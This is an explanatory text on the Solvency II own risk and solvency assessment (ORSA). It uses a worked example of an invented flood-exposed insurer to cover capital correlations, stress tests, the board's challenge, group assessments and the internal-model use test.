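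A firm can also apply different confidence levels to different parts of its capital. Its own funds may include profits it expects to earn on existing policies, and losing those profits hurts shareholders sooner than customers. The Actuarial Association of Europe suggests that a firm might apply 99.5% confidence to the capital that protects policyholders and 97.5% to the capital that protects future profits. This would lower the total capital needed, so the firm would have to explain it carefully.

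EIOPA allows insurers to replace the standard formula's correlations with others that suit their business better. The NAIC calls the relationships between risks one of the most difficult parts of modelling and cautions that historical data are not always the best guide. Thirty years of claims and investment returns may not include a year in which both were very bad, so an insurer has to reason about causes. The invented insurer's offices are in the region where it insures homes, so one flood could produce claims and reduce rents together. This is a good reason to use a correlation above 0.25, but it does not show whether the figure should be 0.4 or 0.6.

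### The invented insurer's result

The insurer keeps Solvency II's valuation rules, its one-year horizon and its 99.5% confidence level. It changes only its view of the risks:

| | Standard formula | Own view | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriting risk | 150 | 190 | Many of its policies cover homes along one river |
| Market risk | 80 | 70 | Long leases should steady the value of its offices |
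| Correlation | 0.25 | 0.5 | One flood could hit both claims and offices |
| Underwriting and market risk combined | 186.8 | 233 | |
| Operational risk | 13.2 | 27 | The own view adds a cyberattack that stops the firm handling claims |
| **Total** | **200** | **260** | |
| **Own funds of 300 as a share of the total** | **150%** | **115%** | |

The combined figures come from the same calculation with different inputs:

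√(150² + 80² + 2 × 0.25 × 150 × 80) ≈ 186.8

√(190² + 70² + 2 × 0.5 × 190 × 70) ≈ 233

The insurer adds operational risk in full, without assuming that it would offset other losses.

The board has set a limit of 120% for cover on the firm's own view. At 115%, the insurer is below the limit and would need own funds of 312 to meet it, 12 more than it has.

That shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. If the true figure for underwriting risk is between 170 and 210, the firm's total need is between about 241 and 279, and its cover is between 107% and 125%, a range that includes the board's limit. EIOPA lets the firm record its need as a range, and expects it to document how it assessed uncertainty in its data and parameters. A range is less convenient than a single ratio, but directors who see only 115% may think the calculation is far more exact than it is.

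### Stresses and the business plan

A one-in-200 figure gives the size of a loss but not the events that cause it. Insurers therefore also run stress tests, in which they take a particular event, such as a flood followed by a fall in property prices, and work through its effects on claims, investments and cash. Respondents to EIOPA's 2014 consultation complained that EU law did not prescribe these tests for the ORSA. EIOPA answered that a firm cannot plan for the future without analysing possible scenarios and cannot prepare properly if it leaves out the very unfavourable ones.

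The firm can vary one assumption at a time or combine several. It can also run a reverse stress test, which starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes. The invented insurer's own funds exceed its SCR by 100, so it might ask what could use up that margin. A flood that cost 70 and a fall of 30 in the value of its offices would together use it up.

If a stress test starts from an overly optimistic business plan, the firm will appear to survive events that would ruin it. The Actuarial Association of Europe gives the example of an insurer that plans to spend €1 million to cut its expenses to 60% of their present level within three years. If the insurer values its policies today as though the savings were certain, its liabilities fall before it has saved anything. It could instead recognise each saving only after it appears in actual expenses or, if it doubted the plan,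 assume that only about half of the savings would materialise. The association rules out the first treatment for the reported Solvency II balance sheet, and an insurer that uses it in its ORSA should at least show the result without it.

The insurer then projects its needs over at least its business planning period. The Dutch Association of Insurers recommends a minimum of three years. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe, the German regulator BaFin requires life insurers with long-term guarantees to project much further ahead, to 2031, when temporary relief from the Solvency II rules runs out.

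The invented insurer plans to grow. It expects both its own solvency needs and its SCR to rise by 10% a year, and it expects to retain profits of 20 a year:

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own funds | 300 | 320 | 340 | 360 |
| Own solvency needs | 260 | 286 | 315 | 346 |
| Cover on own view | 115% | 112% | 108% | 104% |
| SCR | 200 | 220 | 242 | 266 |
| Cover of SCR | 150% | 145% | 140% | 135% |

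Cover falls even though nothing goes wrong in this projection, because retained profits add less than 7% a year to own funds while the needs grow by 10%. By the third year the firm would need own funds of about 415 to meet the board's limit, 55 more than it expects to have. SCR cover of 135% would still look comfortable to a director who saw only that figure.

The quality of the own funds also matters. Guideline 10 requires the insurer to consider when it will have to repay any of them. If 40 of the 300 were subordinated debt (which ranks behind policyholders' claims) maturing in the second year, the firm would end the plan with 320 unless it replaced the debt. It would then cover only 92% of its solvency needs as it estimates them, but still 120% of its SCR.

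Under Guideline 11, the actuarial function (the people who oversee the calculation of technical provisions) must advise on whether the firm would continue to comply with the rules on provisions and identify the risks that come from uncertainty in the calculation. If the invented insurer's provisions were 800, an underestimate of 2.5% would cancel a year's retained profit.

A projection can also assume a recovery that may never happen. After a 40% fall in share prices, an insurer's experts might expect the market to recover within two years. The Actuarial Association of Europe would let the insurer include that recovery in the scenario that runs from one year-end to the next, but not in its calculation of regulatory capital for share-price risk at any year-end. Otherwise the expected recovery would reduce the capital the insurer appears to need while prices were still low.

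### Whether management actions would work

An assessment overstates the damage from a disaster if it ignores how managers would respond, and understates it if it assumes every response will succeed. EIOPA expects the insurer to estimate the financial effect of each management action, identify any conditions it depends on, and explain how the firm would carry it out under stress. The Actuarial Association of Europe adds the likely delay and the firm's record with similar actions.

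Suppose a flood costs the invented insurer 100. Its own funds fall to 200, which equals its SCR but is only 77% of its own solvency needs. It plans to issue new subordinated debt of 60, cancel the dividend and buy more reinsurance. The debt alone would raise own funds to 260, enough to cover its own solvency needs in full again.

The plan looks weaker in the circumstances in which the insurer would need it. Other insurers along the river would be trying to raise money at the same time, and EIOPA specifically tells firms to consider this. Investors might wait until the final cost of the flood was clear. If the firm could raise only 30, its cover would be 88%. Until the money arrived, it would have no margin above its SCR, so a modest further loss would put it in breach. Cancelling the dividend might save little, because a firm that had just lost 100 would have little profit to distribute.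 Reinsurance would probably cost more after the flood and would not cover the losses already incurred.

An action the firm has arranged in advance deserves more credit than one it only intends to take. A signed reinsurance contract is better evidence than a plan to buy reinsurance, and a bank's binding commitment is better evidence than a good relationship with the bank. The assessment should show results with and without the planned actions, so the board can see how much of the firm's safety depends on them.

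### Testing whether the standard formula fits

The hypothetical insurer's own solvency needs exceed its SCR by 60. According to paragraph 2.55 of EIOPA's explanatory text, however, comparing the two totals is unlikely to show whether the standard formula fits the firm. The firm may have chosen a different confidence level or time horizon, or counted management actions that the SCR leaves out.

The effect of the confidence level alone can be large. If losses follow a normal distribution, the capital needed to cover unexpected losses is a fixed multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple is 2.576 at 99.5% confidence and 3.090 at 99.9%. An insurer that agreed with every assumption behind an SCR of 200, but wanted 99.9% confidence, would therefore need

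200 × 3.090 / 2.576 ≈ 240.

Its risks would be the same as before. Extreme flood losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts, so the increase could be larger.

Using a different confidence level can also hide a real deviation. At 97.5%, the multiple is 1.960, and the invented insurer's need would fall from 260 to about 198. The two totals would then be almost identical, even though the formula would still underestimate the firm's flood risk.

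The insurer should therefore begin by comparing the formula's assumptions, which EIOPA has published, with its own business. EIOPA asks it to look for risks that the formula omits, overestimates or underestimates. The insurer should rank its risks, examine how sensitive the SCR is to the main parameters, and consider the effects of reinsurance and diversification. Under Guideline 12, it may start with a qualitative analysis and stop there if it finds no significant deviation. A small motor insurer with ordinary customers across a whole country might reasonably stop at that point, but the invented insurer could not, because its dependence on one river is an obvious deviation from the formula's assumptions.

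For the deviations that matter, the insurer needs numbers on the SCR's own terms. It keeps the same valuation, one-year horizon and 99.5% confidence, leaves out future management actions that the SCR does not count, and replaces one assumption at a time:

| Change | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Underwriting risk from 150 to 190 | +37.0 |
| Market risk from 80 to 70 | −5.5 |
| Correlation from 0.25 to 0.5 | +14.7 |
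| Operational risk from 13.2 to 27 | +13.8 |
| **Total difference** | **+60** |

The whole gap comes from the firm's view of its risks, because its own estimate already used the SCR's terms. The size of each effect depends slightly on the order of the changes. For example, changing the correlation first would add 15.4. But flood risk accounts for more than half of the gap in either case.

The breakdown also shows that the formula overstates the firm's market risk. At another insurer, an overestimate of one risk could cancel an underestimate of another, so the totals would match despite two serious deviations.

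These figures show how much the insurer's assumptions matter, but the firm still has to defend 190 as a better estimate than 150. It could apply the river's past floods to the homes it insures today, compare the results of two flood models, or ask what reinsurers would charge for the same risk. It should test its reduction in market risk just as rigorously. If the firm investigates only the assumptions that move its needs in one direction, its estimate will be biased, and understating those needs is worse than overstating them.

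Guideline 12 gives no percentage at which a deviation becomes significant. If the formula produces 200 and the firm believes it needs 260 on the same terms, the formula would be hard to defend as a good fit. EIOPA then expects the firm to consider reducing its risks, bringing them closer to the formula's assumptions, applying to use its own parameters where the rules allow, or developing a full or partial internal model. The supervisor may also consider a capital add-on.

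### How a firm can reach a convenient answer

The invented insurer has own funds of 300, so its estimated solvency need must be no more than 250 to meet the board's limit of 120%. It can reach that figure without changing any policy or investment by assuming a correlation below about 0.33 and keeping its other assumptions the same. At the standard formula's correlation of 0.25, its need is 245 and its cover is 122%. The firm has no data that could clearly distinguish 0.3 from 0.5, so a manager who preferred the lower figure could defend it quite easily.

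An insurer can preserve that answer by choosing a short horizon. Even with a correlation of 0.25, the planned growth would reduce cover to 119% after one year and 110% after three, but an insurer that focused on its current position would report that it was within its limit. It could get a similar result from a longer projection that assumed slower growth than its sales managers were planning.

Assumptions about management actions can also lower the estimate. If the insurer kept the correlation at 0.5 but assumed that it would buy enough reinsurance to reduce underwriting risk from 190 to 170, its solvency need would fall to 241 and its cover would rise to 125%. That assumption would be reasonable if the insurer had already signed the reinsurance contract, but much less so if it had not yet asked for a price.

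Firms have reasons to want a lower estimate of their solvency needs. The Actuarial Association of Europe describes a concern that an insurer's own estimate could become binding once the supervisor receives it, and stop the firm from paying dividends even though it meets every regulatory requirement. The association argues that such estimates are most useful when they are not binding. The managers who choose the assumptions may also have a personal interest in the dividend or the growth plan, and may not notice that this interest has influenced their judgement.

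The main safeguard in the guidelines is the record of the assessment. EIOPA expects it to be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate, and to give reasons for the assumptions, the confidence level, the planned management actions and the firm's method for setting correlations. It would help if the firm also reported how far each important assumption could move before the conclusion changed. For example, if the report showed that the firm met its limit at a correlation of 0.32 but missed it at 0.34, a director would know to ask about the correlation.

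Comparing the assessment with the previous year's can reveal a convenient change in assumptions. The NAIC asks American groups to compare their risk capital with the year before and explain the differences. If the invented insurer had used a correlation of 0.5 last year and 0.3 this year, with its homes and offices in the same places, it would need to explain the change. The comparison would not expose a firm that had used 0.3 since its first ORSA.

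## The board's part in the assessment

A manager who wants to pay a dividend can choose a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.5 and defend it quite well, so someone with authority over that manager has to question the choice. In the EU, that is the board's job. Under Guideline 2 of EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015), directors should take an active part in the ORSA, including by steering how the firm carries it out and challenging the results.

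Paragraphs 2.10 to 2.13 of the explanatory text describe this work in more detail. Directors need to understand the firm's risks and why each one calls for capital or some other remedy. They challenge the list of risks and the assessment of each, and tell managers what to do if certain risks materialise. They also challenge the assumptions behind the SCR, which many directors probably regard as settled because the formula is set by law. They approve the short-term and long-term capital plan, including alternatives that would keep the firm above its capital requirements in unexpectedly bad conditions.

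This gives directors decisions that technical staff would otherwise make by default, but it does not require them to do calculations. When the data are not enough to determine a correlation, the choice depends partly on how cautious the firm wants to be, which is for the board to decide.

If EIOPA's proposed cuts removed Guideline 2, directors would keep their legal responsibility but lose a plain description of what it involves.

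### One yearly cycle

The board's work starts before the calculations. Under Guideline 17 in *Section 4* (2015) of EIOPA's guidelines on governance, directors set the firm's risk appetite and overall risk limits. They also approve the ORSA policy, which describes the process, methods, data standards, frequency of stress tests and events that would trigger an extra assessment.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (2016) sets out its own version of these expectations in supervisory statement SS19/16. It asks for a separate policy document that is detailed rather than generic. Its examples of good practice include a description of everyone's role, an explanation of how the board owns the process, and a requirement that the board approve the policy at least once a year.

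Suppose the invented insurer's board meets in November. It confirms that own funds should be at least 120% of the firm's own solvency needs, asks for a three-year projection, and requests a scenario in which a flood and a fall in office prices happen in the same winter. It also decides that any single loss above €30 million will trigger a new assessment. The board needs to set the limit before it sees the results, because directors who already knew that cover was 115% could choose a limit of 110% and report no shortfall.

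The board sees a draft in March. EIOPA does not require a meeting at this stage, but directors can hardly challenge the list of risks once the risk team has finished modelling them. The most useful paper would show the few assumptions that affect the result most, with last year's values beside them. It would also describe unquantified risks, such as the firm's dependence on one broker.

In May the board receives the final results. Cover is 115% now and would fall to 104% in three years if the firm grew by 10% a year. The directors cannot approve that plan without breaking their own limit, so they ask for alternatives. More reinsurance would reduce the firm's solvency needs from €260 million to €241 million, and the firm could also grow more slowly:

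| Plan | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10%, no new reinsurance | 115% | 112% | 108% | 104% |
| Growth of 10%, more reinsurance | 125% | 121% | 117% | 112% |
| Growth of 7.5%, more reinsurance | 125% | 124% | 122% | 120% |
| Growth of 7.5%, more reinsurance costing €3 million a year | 125% | 122% | 120% | 117% |

The first three rows assume that the firm still retains €20 million of profit a year. The last row shows that slower growth and more reinsurance keep the firm within its limit only if the reinsurance costs almost nothing. A director who asks for the price would therefore expose the plan's weak point, and the board might then limit new policies along the river as well.

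The directors also have to give instructions for a bad year. They could order the finance director to suspend the dividend and draw on a committed source of capital as soon as flood losses pass €50 million, without waiting for the next meeting. The directors can agree on this more easily in May than during a flood, when shareholders would be pressing them and they might hope that claims will turn out smaller.

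After the board has approved the process and the results, the firm should tell relevant staff at least the results and conclusions. Here, those staff include the underwriters, who decide which homes to insure. The firm may send its supervisor the same report that its directors used, if it is detailed enough. This saves work and removes the temptation to write a more reassuring version for the supervisor.

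Some British insurers also give directors an "ORSA dashboard", which follows the structure of the report but contains current figures. The PRA encourages such methods because they let a board revisit its decisions during the year. At the invented firm, a dashboard could show by September that the number of insured homes along the river was growing faster than the board had agreed.

### The record of the board's challenge

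EIOPA's guidelines include the board's challenge process in the list of what a firm should record about each ORSA, but do not describe what this record should look like. The PRA goes further and expects the ORSA report to show the board's sign-off, the main conclusions and the management actions agreed. It also expects good evidence of the discussion behind the report, and suggests keeping a log of key decisions, the documents directors used and a list of follow-up actions for named people.

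A firm could record the March meeting like this:

> The chief risk officer presented the draft ORSA. The directors discussed it in depth and challenged the key assumptions. Management answered all questions, and the board noted the draft.

Or it could write:

> Ms Lind asked why long leases justified reducing market risk from 80 to 70, since two of the largest tenants have offices beside the river. The chief risk officer confirmed that tenants may stop paying rent if a flood closes a building. At 80, solvency needs would be 267 instead of 260, and cover would be 112%. Mr Haas thought the firm's own buildings insurance would replace the rent. The board kept 80 for now and asked the finance director to bring the policy to the May meeting.

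The vaguer minute contains the word "challenged", which might satisfy a reviewer using a checklist, but it doesn't show which assumptions the directors doubted. The detailed minute records an assumption that made the firm look safer, the size of its effect, a disagreement and the person who must resolve it.

If the buildings insurance does cover two years of lost rent and the board accepts 70 after all in May, the final figure is the same as in the first draft, even though the challenge was real and the firm learned something about its offices. Counting how often boards change the numbers would therefore be a poor test. It would also reward managers for planting an error for the directors to correct.

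Detailed minutes can also mislead, because a company secretary can write up a rehearsed question as carefully as a spontaneous one. The earlier drafts, the papers sent to directors and the follow-up work are harder to invent afterwards, particularly if other staff had to act on them.

### An attestation instead of a challenge

The US model act relies on an executive's signed attestation. An American board can do everything that EIOPA expects, but it can also ignore its copy of the report.

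There is a reasonable case for the American rule. The executive who signs knows the process and can take sole responsibility for it, whereas directors who share responsibility can each assume that another has read the details. A regulator can also check whether the board received a copy far more easily than whether the board thought about it. A legal duty to challenge can also become a formality, with managers preparing the questions that directors ask.

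The case for the EU approach is that directors approve the dividend and the growth plan, and managers whose bonuses depend on growth may be poor judges of the assumptions that constrain it. An attestation does little to help because the person who signs it is responsible for the process under review. Directors also have their own interests, and a board dominated by a parent company that wants dividends may steer the assessment towards a low estimate of the capital needed. Guideline 2 gives it the authority to do so.

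The EU rule is better because receiving a copy of a report is very little evidence that a board owns the assessment. But its advantage depends on when directors become involved. If they first see the ORSA as a finished 150-page document, a week before they must approve it, they are in much the same position as an American board that has received its copy.

### Directors who cannot follow the model

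Many directors are non-executives, who oversee the firm without managing it from day to day, and few of them could check a capital model. In Actuarial Post's *Current regulatory issues and PRA expectations*, a speaker addressing non-executives strongly encouraged them to make sure that they received the ORSA in a form they could use. Under the accountability rules the speaker described, the PRA did not expect non-executives to take on executive responsibilities, but it did expect them to have some understanding. According to Barnett Waddingham's *Solvency II briefing for NEDs (and everyone else)*, the regulator held a session for non-executives at firms with internal models, and board understanding of Solvency II was one of the main topics.

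Part of the remedy is better writing. The PRA finds that good ORSA reports often have a clear summary, highlight the key outcomes, point to supporting documents and are not too long. Directors can also ask questions that do not require them to follow the mathematics:

- What would the worst flood of the past fifty years cost with the homes the firm insures today?
- Which assumption would need to change least to put the firm below its limit?
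- What would it take to ruin the firm?
- How do the results look before any management actions?

The PRA's expectations support the last two. The PRA expects firms to run reverse stress tests and to show stress results before and after management actions.

A director who does not know what a correlation is can ask about it but cannot tell whether a confident answer is a good one. Boards therefore need at least one member with technical knowledge, but the others have to avoid leaving the whole subject to that person.

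A small insurer may have no one who can build a projection, so it is sensible to buy the calculation from a consultant. A similar difficulty arises when the consultant also chooses the assumptions, perhaps from a template used for other clients, and the directors see only one set of results. EIOPA's explanatory text rules this out in principle, because a firm does not comply merely by producing a report or filling in templates.

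A board can test whether the assessment is the firm's own by asking its managers, without the consultant present, why market risk is 70 and not 80. It can also ask them to update the estimate when the business changes mid-year. If they need a new contract with the consultant before they can give even a rough answer, the assessment is the consultant's rather than the firm's. A consultant can still help the board challenge managers by reviewing their assumptions for the directors. The consultant has no stake in the dividend, but probably has some interest in being hired again.

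### Subsidiaries that adopt a group document

With its supervisors' approval, an insurance group may write a single ORSA document that covers the group and some or all of its subsidiaries. Each subsidiary in the document still needs its own assessment. Under Guideline 19, the group must explain how the subsidiaries' boards take part in the assessment and approve the outcome. It must also organise the document so that each supervisor can separate out the material on the firm it supervises. The PRA likewise expects a single report to describe each board's involvement and to cover each firm in suitable detail.

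A single document for the whole group avoids repeated work and lets the parent see risks that no subsidiary can, such as several subsidiaries relying on the same reinsurer. But the group's total can make a weak subsidiary look strong.

Suppose the river insurer belongs to a group with one other insurer, in another country, that needs €200 million. If the correlation between their losses is 0.2, the group needs

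√(260² + 200² + 2 × 0.2 × 260 × 200) ≈ €358 million,

which is about €100 million less than the two firms need separately. If the group divides that total in proportion to their separate needs, the river insurer's share is about €203 million. Its own funds of €300 million are then 148% of its needs, compared with 115% when it stands alone.

The customers along the river have a claim on the subsidiary, so the higher figure is relevant to them only if the parent can and will send money after a flood. EIOPA expects groups to assess whether capital is available and transferable within the group. A subsidiary's directors should ask who has promised to send the money, whether the promise is binding, and what would happen if the other insurer's supervisor objected. If the board adopts the group document without asking these questions, it has approved an assessment of the group's solvency rather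 than the subsidiary's.

### When risk officers have influence

Even willing directors depend on the chief risk officer to tell them what could go wrong. Anette Mikes, then at Harvard Business School, spent about a decade studying how risk officers gain or lose influence. Her research concerned banks, but it is one of the closest studies of risk departments from the inside. Mikes (2005), in *Enterprise risk management in action*, used evidence from two large banks to argue that firms practised risk management in systematically different ways. Her 2009 article attributed these differences to what she called calculative culture, meaning managers' attitudes towards measuring risk.

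*From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) added five more banks to those two cases. Mikes did 75 interviews between 2001 and 2005 at the original two banks, which she gave the pseudonyms Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and observed staff at work in Goethebank's risk department. Between 2006 and 2010 she did another 53 interviews at the other five. At four of the seven banks, including Fraser Bank, risk officers tried to measure as much as they could. At the other three, including Goethebank, they treated models as rough indicators and concentrated on scenarios and expert judgement.

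Fraser's risk officers extended their measurements to the point of affecting performance targets and pay, but Mikes found no evidence that the officers regularly influenced major strategic decisions. When a new method assigned much more capital to the bank's fastest-growing unit, the unit fought it for two years, and the head of the team responsible for the method left with his staff. His successor, who came from that unit, won unanimous support for a method that was close to the industry average and made no radical change for any division. When everyone agrees on an ORSA figure, an insurer's board should consider that the people the figure was meant to constrain may have negotiated it.

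At the bank Mikes calls Bank A, the chief risk officer reported trends in expected losses to the board every month, but considered scenarios of major change the responsibility of the chief executive and the board. A senior risk officer at Bank B said after the financial crisis that he had not suggested costly precautions because it was "not my job". Both banks suffered significant losses. Their boards were receiving regular and careful risk reports, but nobody seems to have had the task of raising the possibility of an unlikely disaster with them.

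Goethebank's chief risk officer set the agenda of the board's monthly risk committee. The divisional risk committees spent 15 to 30 minutes on numerical analyses and 45 to 90 minutes on special risk issues. This access did not guarantee that managers would act on the risk team's work. During the European insurance crisis of 2002, the team's capital figures showed that the share portfolio of the group's insurance division was deteriorating, but managers corrected the problem only after losses had appeared in the accounts.

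Risk officers at Bank E had to approve each large loan in advance, which gave them a veto. The deputy chief risk officer recalled rejecting a loan to a sugar company with excellent finances because its business depended on subsidies. The subsidies ended and the company failed. The story is weak evidence of good judgement, because people remember their successes, but it does show that a risk officer with authority before a decision can stop a loan even when the borrower's finances are excellent.

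Risk officers who are enthusiastic about models can also have influence. Bank C's chief risk officer was one such enthusiast, and he received a daily report on the bank's nine largest positions. He accepted that some of the figures might be wrong in order to get them quickly, and this gained him a place in the board's discussions during the crisis. Like his counterparts at Goethebank and Bank E, he seems to have reached decision makers early enough to matter, with information they could use. *How do risk managers become influential?*, a later five-year study of two UK banks, examines how risk managers build personal connections with decision makers and adapt their tools.

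These studies do not establish which style of risk management loses less money. Seven banks are too few, and much of the evidence is risk officers' own accounts of their importance. Circumstances also mattered. Goethebank's leaders were recovering from costly mistakes and were ready to listen. Bank D's risk officers gained a larger part in planning when the crisis made capital scarce, and they expected to lose some of that role when conditions improved.

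An insurer's board can use the ORSA policy to require the chief risk officer to present at least one scenario from outside the model every year, before the directors discuss growth. Without such a rule, the officer would have to ask for time on the agenda in a profitable year, when the directors have the least reason to grant it.

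## Using the assessment in decisions

The river insurer's cover was already below its board's limit in May, and the directors learned that growth of 10% a year would take it further below. EU law requires them to take that result into account when they settle the business plan. An insurer with an internal model must also use the model widely in running the business. A firm can fulfil either duty and neglect the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

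### The use test and the use requirement

Under the use test in Article 120 of the Solvency II Directive, an insurer that calculates its SCR with an internal model must demonstrate that the model is widely used and plays an important role in its governance. This applies particularly to risk management, decision-making, and the assessment and allocation of capital, including the ORSA. The insurer must also recalculate its SCR at intervals consistent with its other uses of the model. If it updates the model every month to set prices, for example, it cannot easily justify recalculating its SCR only once a year.

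The use requirement in Article 45(4) concerns the ORSA rather than the model, so it also binds firms that have no model:

| | Use test (Article 120) | Use requirement (Article 45(4)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Insurers that calculate their SCR with an internal model | Every insurer under Solvency II |
| What they must use | The model | The ORSA, including judgements made outside any model |
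| Where they must use it | Across the system of governance | In strategic decisions |
| If they fail | The supervisor can refuse approval. If an approved model stops complying, the firm must plan to restore compliance or show that the failure is immaterial | No specific penalty; the supervisor uses its general powers |

An insurer can have good evidence for the use test and still breach Article 45(4), for example if its underwriters price every policy with the approved model but its directors buy a rival without looking at the ORSA. Running an approved model is also only part of the ORSA. EIOPA expects the firm to add any material risks that a partial model leaves out, consider how those risks interact with the modelled ones, and look for risks that might require a change to the model.

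### Why regulators want firms to use their own models

Banking supervisors faced this problem first. Basel II let a bank calculate its capital requirement for loans from its own estimates, such as the probability that a borrower would default. Lower estimates reduced the requirement, so a bank had a reason to keep one set of figures for its supervisor and another for its lending. Basel II therefore ruled out estimates that a bank produced only to calculate its capital requirement.

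The Basel Committee's *The IRB Use Test* (2006), a newsletter from the supervisors who wrote Basel II, gives two reasons for this rule. A bank that uses its estimates shows that it trusts them, which gives the supervisor some comfort. It also has a reason to keep them accurate. If it sets interest rates from default probabilities that are too low, it will charge borrowers too little and lose money, which will prompt its managers to look for the cause.

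The Committee of European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Supervisors (CEIOPS), EIOPA's predecessor, applied the same reasoning to insurers when it advised the European Commission on the use test. CEIOPS (2009) asked why a supervisor should trust a model that the firm itself does not trust enough to use. Its founding principle was that the firm's use of the model must be "sufficiently material to result in pressure to improve" the model's quality. It also listed situations that supervisors might treat as failures of the test:

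- The firm calculates the results for its supervisor and has little reason of its own to care about their quality.
- The results could become less accurate or arrive later without anyone at the firm noticing.
- The firm has no process for monitoring and improving the model.
- The model's results look low beside the firm's ORSA, and the firm cannot explain why.

Comparing the model's SCR with the capital need in the ORSA is especially useful because the firm produces both figures. If an insurer calculated an SCR of €200 million with its model and a need of €260 million in its ORSA, on the same terms, the supervisor could ask which figure the directors believed.

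CEIOPS concluded that an insurer must use a single modelling framework both to make decisions and to calculate its regulatory capital, though the framework may contain different tools for traders and risk managers. The Basel Committee was more flexible and let a bank use different figures internally if it documented the differences and showed that they were reasonable. For example, a bank that prices a ten-year loan needs the chance of default over ten years, whereas the capital rules use the chance over one year.

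CEIOPS considered a simpler rule, a list of decisions in which every insurer must use its model, but decided against it. It had collected possible uses, such as designing reinsurance, setting bonuses and pricing products, and sorted them into essential, good, nice to have and irrelevant. But eighteen insurers that it expected to be among the more sophisticated users of models used them for widely different purposes. A firm required to use its model for every item on the list might apply it where it did not fit and make worse decisions, or might not seek approval at all. CEIOPS also thought that firms would be less likely to build a model for their own purposes if the regulator prescribed those purposes.

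It recommended nine principles instead, and accepted that supervisors would have more discretion and would need to consult each other to stay consistent. Basel II had also moved from a detailed draft to a general final text. In *The Use Test for Internal Ratings-Based Approaches under Basel II* (2006), the HKMA, Hong Kong's banking supervisor, said it intended to let banks extend their use of internal ratings in phases because managers needed time to get used to them.

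### Using a poor model because the firm must

A firm's use of its internal model is weaker evidence that managers trust the model when approval depends on that use. The model may give the firm a lower SCR than the standard formula, and the firm can keep the lower SCR only if it uses the model. Managers may therefore put the model's results in every board paper while privately relying on something else. They may also follow a model they know is poor, and the use test then makes their decisions worse.

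The argument about incentives is stronger, but only where mistakes show up quickly. If a motor insurer's model underprices young drivers, claims will exceed premiums within a year or two and the underwriters will complain. If a model underestimates a one-in-200-year flood, the firm has only about a 5% chance of seeing a flood that large in the next ten years (1 − 0.995¹⁰), so everyday use is unlikely to reveal the error, even though the SCR depends on such extreme years.

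Using a model in decisions can also create pressure to make it less accurate. CEIOPS mentions a conflict of interest when senior managers set a model's parameters and their pay depends on its results. At Fraser Bank, in Mikes's study, the fastest-growing unit successfully resisted a method that assigned it more capital, and an outsider would have seen plenty of challenge and revision. Researchers have also found that some banks understated risk in the models they used for their capital requirements.

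The rules contain some protection against poor models. CEIOPS advised that firms must not follow a model's output without question, and that decision makers must know its shortcomings and allow for them. It considered it good practice to record the reasons for a decision whether or not the model supported it. The detailed regulation beneath the directive, which EIOPA publishes in its online rulebook, requires a firm to change its model as soon as possible if validation, which tests the model against experience and new data, shows that it does not comply. The regulation also requires results that distinguish at least between lines of business, categories of risk and major business units. A single total for the whole firm would be little help in deciding how many homes to insure beside a river.

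The Basel Committee calls the use test a necessary supplement to validation, which seems right. The test can expose a model that a firm built only for its supervisor, but it is much less likely to expose one that everyone uses and that is wrong about rare disasters. The use requirement has the same limitation, since a board can conscientiously follow an ORSA that underestimates flood risk.

### Which decisions the ORSA should inform

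Under Guideline 13, EIOPA expects a firm to take the ORSA into account in capital management, business planning, and product development and design. The firm should use the insights it gained during the process as well as the results. If a director discovers that two large tenants have offices beside the river, the firm can use that knowledge when it next buys property, even if the capital figure stays the same.

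EIOPA also expects firms to use the estimate of their solvency needs when deciding which risks to keep or transfer and what premiums to charge. The Dutch Association of Insurers recommends basing the ORSA on the same assumptions as the firm's capital and pricing models. Otherwise the river insurer could hold capital against €190 million of underwriting risk while its underwriters charged premiums that assumed €150 million. The association also wants decisions to take account of factors outside the ORSA, such as market share and accounting results.

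Under paragraph 2.60 of EIOPA's explanatory text, a firm needs to consider a strategic or other major decision through the ORSA before taking it if the decision may materially affect the firm's risks or own funds. Directors should ask whether the effects are desirable, affordable and feasible with the own funds the firm has. The firm does not need a full new assessment each time; it can work out how the decision would change the results of its last one.

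This order matters because the ORSA also has to reflect the business strategy. If the directors approve the strategy before the risk team calculates its capital needs, the assessment reflects the strategy without having influenced it.

If EIOPA's proposed cuts removed Guideline 13, Article 45(4) would still apply, and Article 44 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) would still require firms to integrate risk management well into their decision-making. Neither article mentions product design. The Actuarial Association of Europe warns in its response, *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), that cutting guidance does not automatically reduce the burden on firms, because uncertainty about the rules can also cause friction with supervisors.

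### The river insurer's decision

In May the directors asked what flood reinsurance would cost. A reinsurer now offers a contract for 8 a year, payable now and in each of the next three years (all figures are again in millions of euros). It would reduce the underwriting need from 190 to 160, and the firm's total need from 260 to

√(160² + 70² + 2 × 0.5 × 160 × 70) + 27 ≈ 231.

After the first payment, own funds would be 292, or 126% of that need. This is comfortably above the board's limit of 120%, but the reinsurance would use 8 of the 20 in profit that the firm expects to retain each year. If the firm still grew by 10% a year, its need would reach 308 by the third year and its own funds only 328.

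The directors therefore also look at growth of 4%. The firm would sell fewer policies, and its retained profit before paying for reinsurance would fall from 20 to 18 a year:

| Plan | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10%, no reinsurance | 115% | 112% | 108% | 104% |
| Growth of 10%, reinsurance | 126% | just under 120% | 113% | 107% |
| Growth of 4%, no reinsurance | 115% | 118% | just under 120% | 121% |
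| Growth of 4%, reinsurance | 126% | 126% | 125% | 124% |

The board chooses slower growth with reinsurance. Slower growth without it would save 32 in reinsurance payments and bring the firm back above its limit by the third year. But the firm would spend the next two years below the limit and fully exposed to the river, and the flood could come in either year.

That choice depends only partly on the disputed correlation. If the directors used the standard formula's 0.25 instead of 0.5, the need after reinsurance would be 217, and growth of 10% would still reduce cover to about 114% by the third year. The firm could grow by about 7% a year at the lower correlation, so the correlation affects how far the board should cut growth. But the original plan fails at either value, so the directors can reject it without first agreeing on a correlation that nobody can establish.

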